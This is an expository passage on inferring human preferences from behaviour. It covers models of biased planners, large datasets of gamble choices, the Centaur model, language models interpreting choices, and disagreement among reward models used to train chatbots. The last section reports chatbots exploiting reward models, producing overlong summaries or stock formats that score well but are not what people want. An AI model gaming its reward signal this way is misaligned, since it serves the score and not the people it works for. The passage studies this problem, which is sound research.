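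Another possible explanation for the second route is that the agent wanted noodles and didn't know the neighbourhood's noodle shop was closed. If the program allows for a strong belief that the shop is open, a strong desire for noodles best explains the route. If the agent knows the shop is closed, the route is no evidence of whether it likes noodles. Watching the agent take the same route again wouldn't show which explanation is right, but watching it after someone had told it about the closure might.

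The result also depends on what the program assumes before it sees any behaviour. When Evans and colleagues gave very noisy agents a lower initial probability, the program inferred a preference for the café more confidently.

A bias can make an agent's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with two rewards near a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which it prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from the optimist than from the rational agent.

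### Learning the bias from examples

People have far more biases than anyone has modelled, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a program learn the planner from behaviour. To show what can go wrong when biases are assumed, they describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

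Any reward function can explain an agent's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, so Shah and colleagues had to start with assumptions. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They called this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. It is also too weak by itself, because even observing the agent in a thousand mazes wouldn't rule out the reversed account of it.

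They tried two ways of excluding the reversal. One was to assume that the agent is close to optimal and push the learned planner towards optimal planning. The other was to give the program the rewards for some tasks, so that it could learn the planner from those, then hold it fixed and work out the rewards in the other tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues' 2025 method also depends on examples with known rewards.

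The tests used simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad squares, where a step sometimes took them sideways by chance. Some agents gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too confident or too cautious about slipping. The program represented the planner as a neural network whose layers imitate the usual step-by-step calculation of the best route.

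Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was small compared with what the program lost by using a network. An exact planner with a slightly wrong bias did better than the learned planner, even when the program had tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as planning networks did, so this result may reflect the limits of 2019 networks more than a general problem with learning biases. Even with better networks, the program would still need an assumption that excludes the reversal.

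### A slightly wrong planner

Any model of human planning will be wrong to some extent, so it matters how much its errors distort the inferred rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved that even a small bias, if chosen maliciously, could make the inferred rewards wrong by any amount. But they also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model. They checked these results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

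Under the softmax rule, a tiny bias can have a large effect on the observer's estimates. Suppose an agent would take an action one time in a thousand, and a bias reduces this to one in a million. The bias changes fewer than one choice in a thousand, but it doubles the observer's estimate of how much the agent dislikes the action compared with its usual choice, from 6.9 points to 13.8. The estimate would grow without limit as the bias made the action rarer.

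In other cases, improving the observer's model of the agent improves the inference, as Hong and Bhatia's second result would lead us to hope. In the orchard example, an observer who can set how many points the bench is worth would see the agent switch from the path to the bench at 5 points, because the agent discounts the 10 points for fruit by half. An observer who thinks that a reward keeps 90 per cent of its value after one step calculates that the fruit is worth $5/0.9$, or about 5.6 points. One who assumes 60 per cent gets 8.3, and one who assumes 50 per cent gets the correct value of 10.

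More trials with the same orchard don't help the observer who assumes 90 per cent. They locate the switching point more precisely, so she becomes more confident in her estimate of 5.6. She could discover her mistake by moving the orchard a step further away. The agent would then switch at 2.5 points, and she would calculate that the same fruit was worth only 3.1.

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person has. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in the flashy package. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks were available, as ranked by the true reward function, so the robot becomes confident of the opposite reward function.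 Some mistakes do much less damage than others, so a designer who can't avoid mistakes may be able to favour the safer ones.

### Growing sure of the wrong answer

Evans and colleagues' donut shop example shows how certain a program can become of a wrong conclusion. Their agent went to the donut shop twice and the café once. Suppose it keeps visiting them in that proportion, and that it prefers the café but often gives in to temptation.

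Suppose a program that does not model temptation compares two hypotheses: the agent prefers donuts and goes to the donut shop two times out of three, or it prefers the café and goes there two times out of three. Each visit to the donut shop doubles the odds in favour of donuts, and each visit to the café halves them. If the odds start even and two-thirds of the visits are to the donut shop, the odds in favour of donuts are 2 to 1 after three visits, about a thousand to one after 30, and about $10^{30}$ to one after 300.

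The evidence grows by a third of a bit per visit on average, the same rate at which it accumulates for the true key in Shannon's two-letter language with frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3. Shannon's analyst is justified in her confidence because the true key is on her list. If the true planner is missing from the program's list, the odds can rise just as fast in favour of a wrong answer, and the odds alone don't show whether it is missing.

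A third possibility is that the agent prefers the café but gives in two times out of three. This predicts the visits exactly as well as a preference for donuts does, so more visits to the same shops by the same streets never change the odds between the two explanations. Adding this possibility keeps the program from being misled, but the program still doesn't learn what the agent wants.

Breaking the tie requires moving the shops. Suppose both are far beyond a fork in the road, and the agent can't turn back once it has chosen a branch. An agent that prefers donuts should still choose them two times out of three. An agent that prefers the café is too far from the donuts to feel tempted, so suppose it chooses the café two times out of three. After about 30 trips in this layout, the odds are a thousand to one that the agent prefers the café, which is its true preference.

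The original program, which considers only two possibilities, does worse with the same data. After 30 visits in each layout, the evidence for donuts and the evidence for the café cancel, and the program returns to even odds. If either candidate were true, it should have predicted about 40 of the 60 visits correctly, but each predicted only 30. Checking this would give good reason to suspect that the true planner was missing from the program's list, but would not show which planner to add.

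## Large datasets of human choices

Psychologists can't directly observe a real person's reward function, but they have recorded millions of choices people made in experiments, many of them between gambles. Payoffs and probabilities describe a gamble completely, so rival theories can make exact predictions about which gamble people will choose, and a large enough experiment can show which theory predicts best.

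### Nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, compared theories on 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. The problems came from a set of 13,006 used in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019). That study collected 242,879 answers to the full set on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 16 people answered each problem.

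*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well language models simulate people, includes one of the problems. Machine A has a 95 per cent chance of paying 26 dollars and otherwise costs the participant 1 dollar. Machine B has a 95 per cent chance of paying 21 dollars and otherwise pays 23. On average A pays 24.65 dollars and B pays 21.10, but only A can result in a loss. Participants received a bonus equal to a tenth of one result.

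The variety of problems mattered more than the number of choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier collection of 694,500 decisions on only 270 problems. The most popular modern version of prospect theory predicted better than a simpler version with so few problems, but worse with thousands.

The theories differ in how many things they allow to influence a choice. If a gamble pays $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, the simplest theory values it at its average payoff, $\sum_i p_i x_i$. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its utility $u(x_i)$, since a second hundred dollars may matter less to someone than the first. Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a weight $w(p_i)$, since people may treat a small chance as if it were larger. Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to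 search for the best $u$ and $w$ instead of choosing the formulas themselves. They trained on about 9,000 problems and tested on the rest, counting a prediction as correct if it matched the gamble that most participants chose.

| Theory | How it values a gamble | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$ | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | $\sum_i w(p_i)\,u(x_i)$ | 82.3% |
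| Mixture of theories | as in prospect theory, but $u$ and $w$ depend on both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | it doesn't; it turns both gambles directly into a probability of choosing one | 84.8% |

None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory on these data. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. The mixture of theories does this with two utility functions and two weighting functions, and the pair of gambles determines how much each counts. One utility function gives losses more weight than gains, and one weighting function exaggerates small chances.

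Most of these results describe groups, and a group can look as if it has two utility functions just because its members differ. But when Peterson and colleagues adjusted both the mixture and prospect theory to individual participants, the mixture still did slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

### Curved utility or weighted chances

Suppose a participant, Nora, turns down a 50 per cent chance of 110 dollars and takes a sure 50 dollars. The gamble pays 55 dollars on average, 5 more than she took. Curved utility could explain her choice. If $u(x) = x^{0.8}$, the sure 50 is worth 22.9 and the gamble only $0.5 \times 110^{0.8} \approx 21.5$.

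Or she may value every dollar equally but treat a 50 per cent chance as if it were 42 per cent. The gamble is then worth $0.42 \times 110 = 46.2$, which is again less than 50. (The weights in this example are close to those that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. Peterson and colleagues found a much weaker distortion.)

These explanations predict different choices when Nora is offered either a 90 per cent chance of 60 dollars or a sure 50 dollars. With the curved utility, the gamble has a utility of $0.9 \times 60^{0.8} \approx 23.8$, compared with $50^{0.8} \approx 22.9$ for the sure 50 dollars, so she should accept the gamble. With weighted chances, she treats 90 per cent as 71 per cent, which makes the gamble worth 42.6 dollars, so she should refuse it.

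If she refuses, that would favour weighted chances as the explanation, although a more sharply curved utility function would also make her refuse. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the sure 50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble 6.97. A third problem, a 5 per cent chance of 600 dollars, tests this possibility.

| Gamble offered against a sure 50 dollars | Average payoff | Utility $x^{0.8}$ | Utility $\sqrt{x}$ | Weighted chances |
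|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 110 | 55 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 90% chance of 60 | 54 | accept | refuse | refuse |
| 5% chance of 600 | 30 | refuse | refuse | accept |

The third gamble pays only 30 on average, so nobody whose utility function flattens as payoffs grow would prefer it to a sure 50. Someone who treats 5 per cent as 13 per cent values it at 78 and takes it. A utility curve that rises steeply somewhere before 600 could also explain that choice, but it would have to fit every other problem with a payoff near 600, whatever the probability. Payoffs and probabilities recur in thousands of combinations, as letters do in crossing words, so a wrong curve soon fails to fit some of the choices. Real participants are inconsistent, so researchers need many answers to each kind of problem, but in this respect Dennett is right to expect that more facts of the ordinary kind will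 decide between the explanations.

### Mistake or taste

Now suppose Nora's answers have settled the matter in favour of weighted chances. We can still explain the weights in two ways.

On the *mistake account*, Nora wants money and handles probabilities badly. On the *feelings account*, she handles probabilities correctly but cares about more than money. She would hate to miss a prize that was almost hers, so a 90 per cent chance of 60 dollars comes with dread that lowers its value to her from its average payoff of 54 dollars to 42.60, a drop of 11.40. She also enjoys a long shot, so a 5 per cent chance of 600 dollars comes with excitement worth 48. If we calculate the feelings this way for every gamble, the two accounts predict the same choices.

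A machine that gambles on her behalf has to choose between the two accounts. On the mistake account, it should take the 90 per cent chance of 60 and decline the long shot. On the feelings account, it should decline the 90 per cent chance and take the long shot.

The feelings account resembles the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is, because we inferred the feelings from the choices. But it isn't absurd, since people do buy lottery tickets for the excitement and dread narrow misses. Someone could show Nora the results of a thousand such gambles and see whether her choices change. If they did, she might have corrected a mistake, or the demonstration might have dulled her feelings. Peterson and colleagues didn't claim that their data could settle this. They wrote that turning their descriptive theory into a normative one, a theory of how people ought to choose, would also require human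 ingenuity.

The best readable theory makes the normative question harder. If Nora uses one utility function for some pairs of gambles and another for other pairs, a machine that serves her has to decide which one represents what she wants. One may be a distortion, or what she wants may really depend on what else is on offer. The unrestricted network predicts slightly better but contains no utility function.

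The rules for paying participants raise a similar problem. *SimBench*'s version of the instructions tells participants to aim for as many dollars as possible, and sets the bonus to zero if the result is negative. Anyone who followed these instructions strictly would treat a $1 loss and a $50 loss alike, because both result in a bonus of zero. A participant who still avoids the larger loss may have overlooked the rule, or may dislike seeing a big loss on the screen even when it is imaginary.

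Choices are easier to judge when one gamble's worst result is better than the other's best. Some participants still pick the worse gamble, but hardly anyone would say that they wanted less money. Bourgin and colleagues also excluded people who chose the gamble on the same side of the screen in more than 80 per cent of trials. Judged strictly by their behaviour, these people could have preferred that side. Excluding them was sensible, but it was a normative assumption that the researchers made before fitting any theory.

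### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, studied far more than gambles. They collected 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on learning, memory, decision-making and other subjects. To create a model they called Centaur, they rewrote each participant's session as text and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the responses. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained only newly added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

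Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants whose data they had held back. Its average log loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for specialist models that psychologists designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual in training language models, Centaur typically gave a participant's actual response a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialist models. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

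Centaur also predicted behaviour in experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a task that had two. Centaur also predicted people's answers in a test of logical reasoning better than Llama did, even though Binz and colleagues had deliberately left that subject out of the training.

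Predicting a person's next choice is easier than generating a whole sequence of humanlike choices. Suppose someone chooses the left of two machines 53 times, notices that it has stopped paying out, and chooses the right one for the next 47 turns. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first. But if the same rule generates the choices, it never switches machines.

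In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a rule of this kind to explain why they tested Centaur in both ways. In one task, the first machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. Centaur predicted other players' choices better than Llama, but when it played by itself, it adapted less well to the swap and in some runs stayed with one machine throughout. The other players were simulated with a simple learning formula, so the result is weaker evidence about human behaviour than it may seem.

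Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with human data from another task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be correct.

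In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) made a more basic objection. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but they thought a system like Centaur could learn to predict people whose memories worked that way. It would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, so we can learn little about how minds work from its success. Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. In some economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35 per cent for an artificial player with matched statistics. This shows that the trained Centaur is tuned to human behaviour, but it doesn't address the objection that the same method could have tuned it to almost anything.

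Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, accepted that the collection of experiments is valuable but disputed what Centaur contributes to theory. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, they found in tests that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

Even if Centaur passed all these tests, we couldn't learn from it what anyone wants, because it only gives a probability for each response to a described situation. If it were trained on the smoker's life, it could predict that he will buy cigarettes this evening, tell a friend that he wants to quit, and sign at the clinic. A better Centaur would bring a real observer closer to knowing the smoker's whole policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who knows it.

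Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find an explanation that people can read. In one experiment, participants compared two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the explanation that participants chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. This explanation fitted the data much less well than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the explanation didn't, and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new explanation fitted as well as Centaur did.

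This is good evidence of how participants chose, but not of whether the method served them well. Someone who counts ratings without considering the experts' reliability may be making a mistake, or saving effort on a decision that doesn't matter much to them.

### What people say they want

Data on choices between gambles don't include people's judgements of those choices, but people write a great deal about their lives. They say what they hope for, complain about their own habits and describe decisions they regret. They also comment on one another's mistakes, and psychologists have published many studies of biases. Training a program on this text exposes it to judgements that the choice data leave out, so perhaps text can supply the missing normative assumptions without anyone having to write them down as rules.

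This idea has some merit. Shannon's analyst learns English from unenciphered messages, and text about wants and regrets looks like a similar source for an interpreter of behaviour. Such text contains both halves of a planner-reward pair. Someone who writes "I wanted to save money, but I panicked and sold" reports a desire and blames panic for the action that went against it.

But writing is also something people do. The smoker's policy already includes telling his friend "I want to quit", and that remark fits both the contented account and the reversed account. An interpreter has to assume that he is telling the truth to treat the remark as evidence that he wants to quit. Lewis made truthfulness one of his constraints for the same reason.

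Truthfulness in Lewis's sense requires the smoker to say only what he believes. This counts against the contented account, on which he says he wants to quit to avoid an awkward conversation, but not against the reversed account, on which he sincerely but wrongly believes he would be better off without cigarettes. Ruling out the reversed account takes a further assumption, that people know what they want. An interpreter can check people's statements about the weather by looking out of the window, and find that most are true. She can't check their statements about desires this way, so she has to suppose that people who are reliable about rain are also reliable about themselves.

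More text could still help. Suppose thousands of former smokers wrote that they were glad they had quit, and hardly any wrote that they missed it. Most of us would take this as a reason to believe that a current smoker smokes because he is weak-willed. This inference assumes that he is like them and that their later opinion is the one to trust, although quitting may have changed what they want. These assumptions are reasonable, and much better than none, but they would be more controversial if applied to people who gave up dessert.

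Text also gives a selective picture of behaviour. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles. A language model trained on edited text may therefore overestimate how consistent people are.

### Language models as interpreters

Liu and colleagues tested this by asking language models, including GPT-4o, to predict which gamble a participant would choose in each of the 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always takes the higher average payoff, while human choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's error score implies that it predicted the gamble with the higher average payoff in about 97 per cent of problems. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with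 people's actual choices. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to the human choices.

"Rational" here means choosing the option with the highest average payoff. By this definition, Nora would be irrational to refuse a 50 per cent chance of 110 dollars, even if she refused only because extra money matters less to her. Liu and colleagues therefore showed that the models' predictions follow average payoffs more closely than people's choices do. To conclude that people were making mistakes, we would also have to assume that they cared only about average payoff.

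The models did much better at a second task, inferring what people want from their choices. The task came from a 2017 experiment by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 of someone else's choices between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each showed that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, taking one sweet instead of two others shows a stronger preference than taking it instead of one other. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a standard model that applies Bayes' rule and assumes the chooser usually takes the better option.

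GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 in a version with electric shocks instead of sweets. So the models and people interpret others' choices in much the same way, and both treat the chooser as close to rational.

This agreement is useful if a machine has to explain its conclusions to people, but it is weak evidence that the conclusions are right. Neither the participants nor the models found out what the chooser actually liked, so the experiment measured whether they interpreted choices the same way, not whether their interpretations were correct. The agreement also makes it harder for people to notice when a program misinterprets someone. If a program infers from the smoker's repeated cigarette purchases that he likes smoking, a person who interprets choices the same way may see no error.

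The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models from several families on a wide range of experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. These experiments tested the models' own responses rather than how they predict or interpret people. Still, the gap that Liu and colleagues found in predicting gambles may be narrower in current models. Even if a model predicted Nora's choices perfectly, that wouldn't be a reason to prefer either the mistake account or the feelings account.

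### Reward models that part company

Developers already use inferred preferences to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$, given a request $x$, is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}},$$

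where $r$ is the score. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every answer to a request changes nothing. That ambiguity is harmless as long as we compare answers to one request at a time.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for a more serious kind of ambiguity. They trained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the selection of training text. They then made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, all trained on the same human judgements.

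On familiar material, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with people's choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For answers from a helpful assistant, the average was 69.2 per cent and the standard deviation 0.6 points. Equally accurate judges can still disagree, as Ella's interpreters showed. Two reward models that are each right 70 per cent of the time could disagree on up to 60 per cent of the pairs.

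The differences became important when Eisenstein and colleagues used the scores to choose between answers. They had a language model write 16 answers to a request, and each reward model picked the best. Two reward models built on different starting networks picked different answers more than half the time, at every size, for both summaries and assistant answers. Each also scored its own picks much higher than the others did. When they trained a language model to score well on one reward model, the reward models' scores for the results differed more, especially if the training let the language model move far from its original behaviour.

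Searching for a high score tends to lead towards answers on which reward models disagree and about which the training data contained little information. Among many candidate answers, the one with the highest score is often one that the reward model has overrated, and another reward model is unlikely to have overrated it by the same amount.

One remedy is to combine several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. This helped, especially when the reward models had different starting networks. Eisenstein and colleagues noted that later methods, which need less compute, varied only the last stage of training, so the combined models shared a starting network.

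Combining reward models didn't help where they all made the same error. Language models trained for good summaries wrote summaries that were too long, those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and the assistants overused stock formats. None of the reward models gave these outputs low scores, so comparing their scores didn't reveal the errors.

These experiments used small networks by today's standards and limited data, with about 22,000 comparisons for the assistant task. Developers can also ask people to compare the new answers on which the reward models disagree, which would show which model best predicts people's judgements. But if people choose longer summaries because length looks like thoroughness, further comparisons will make every reward model favour length. The developers would then have to decide whether readers want long summaries or are choosing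 them by mistake, as the machine had to decide about Nora's gambles.
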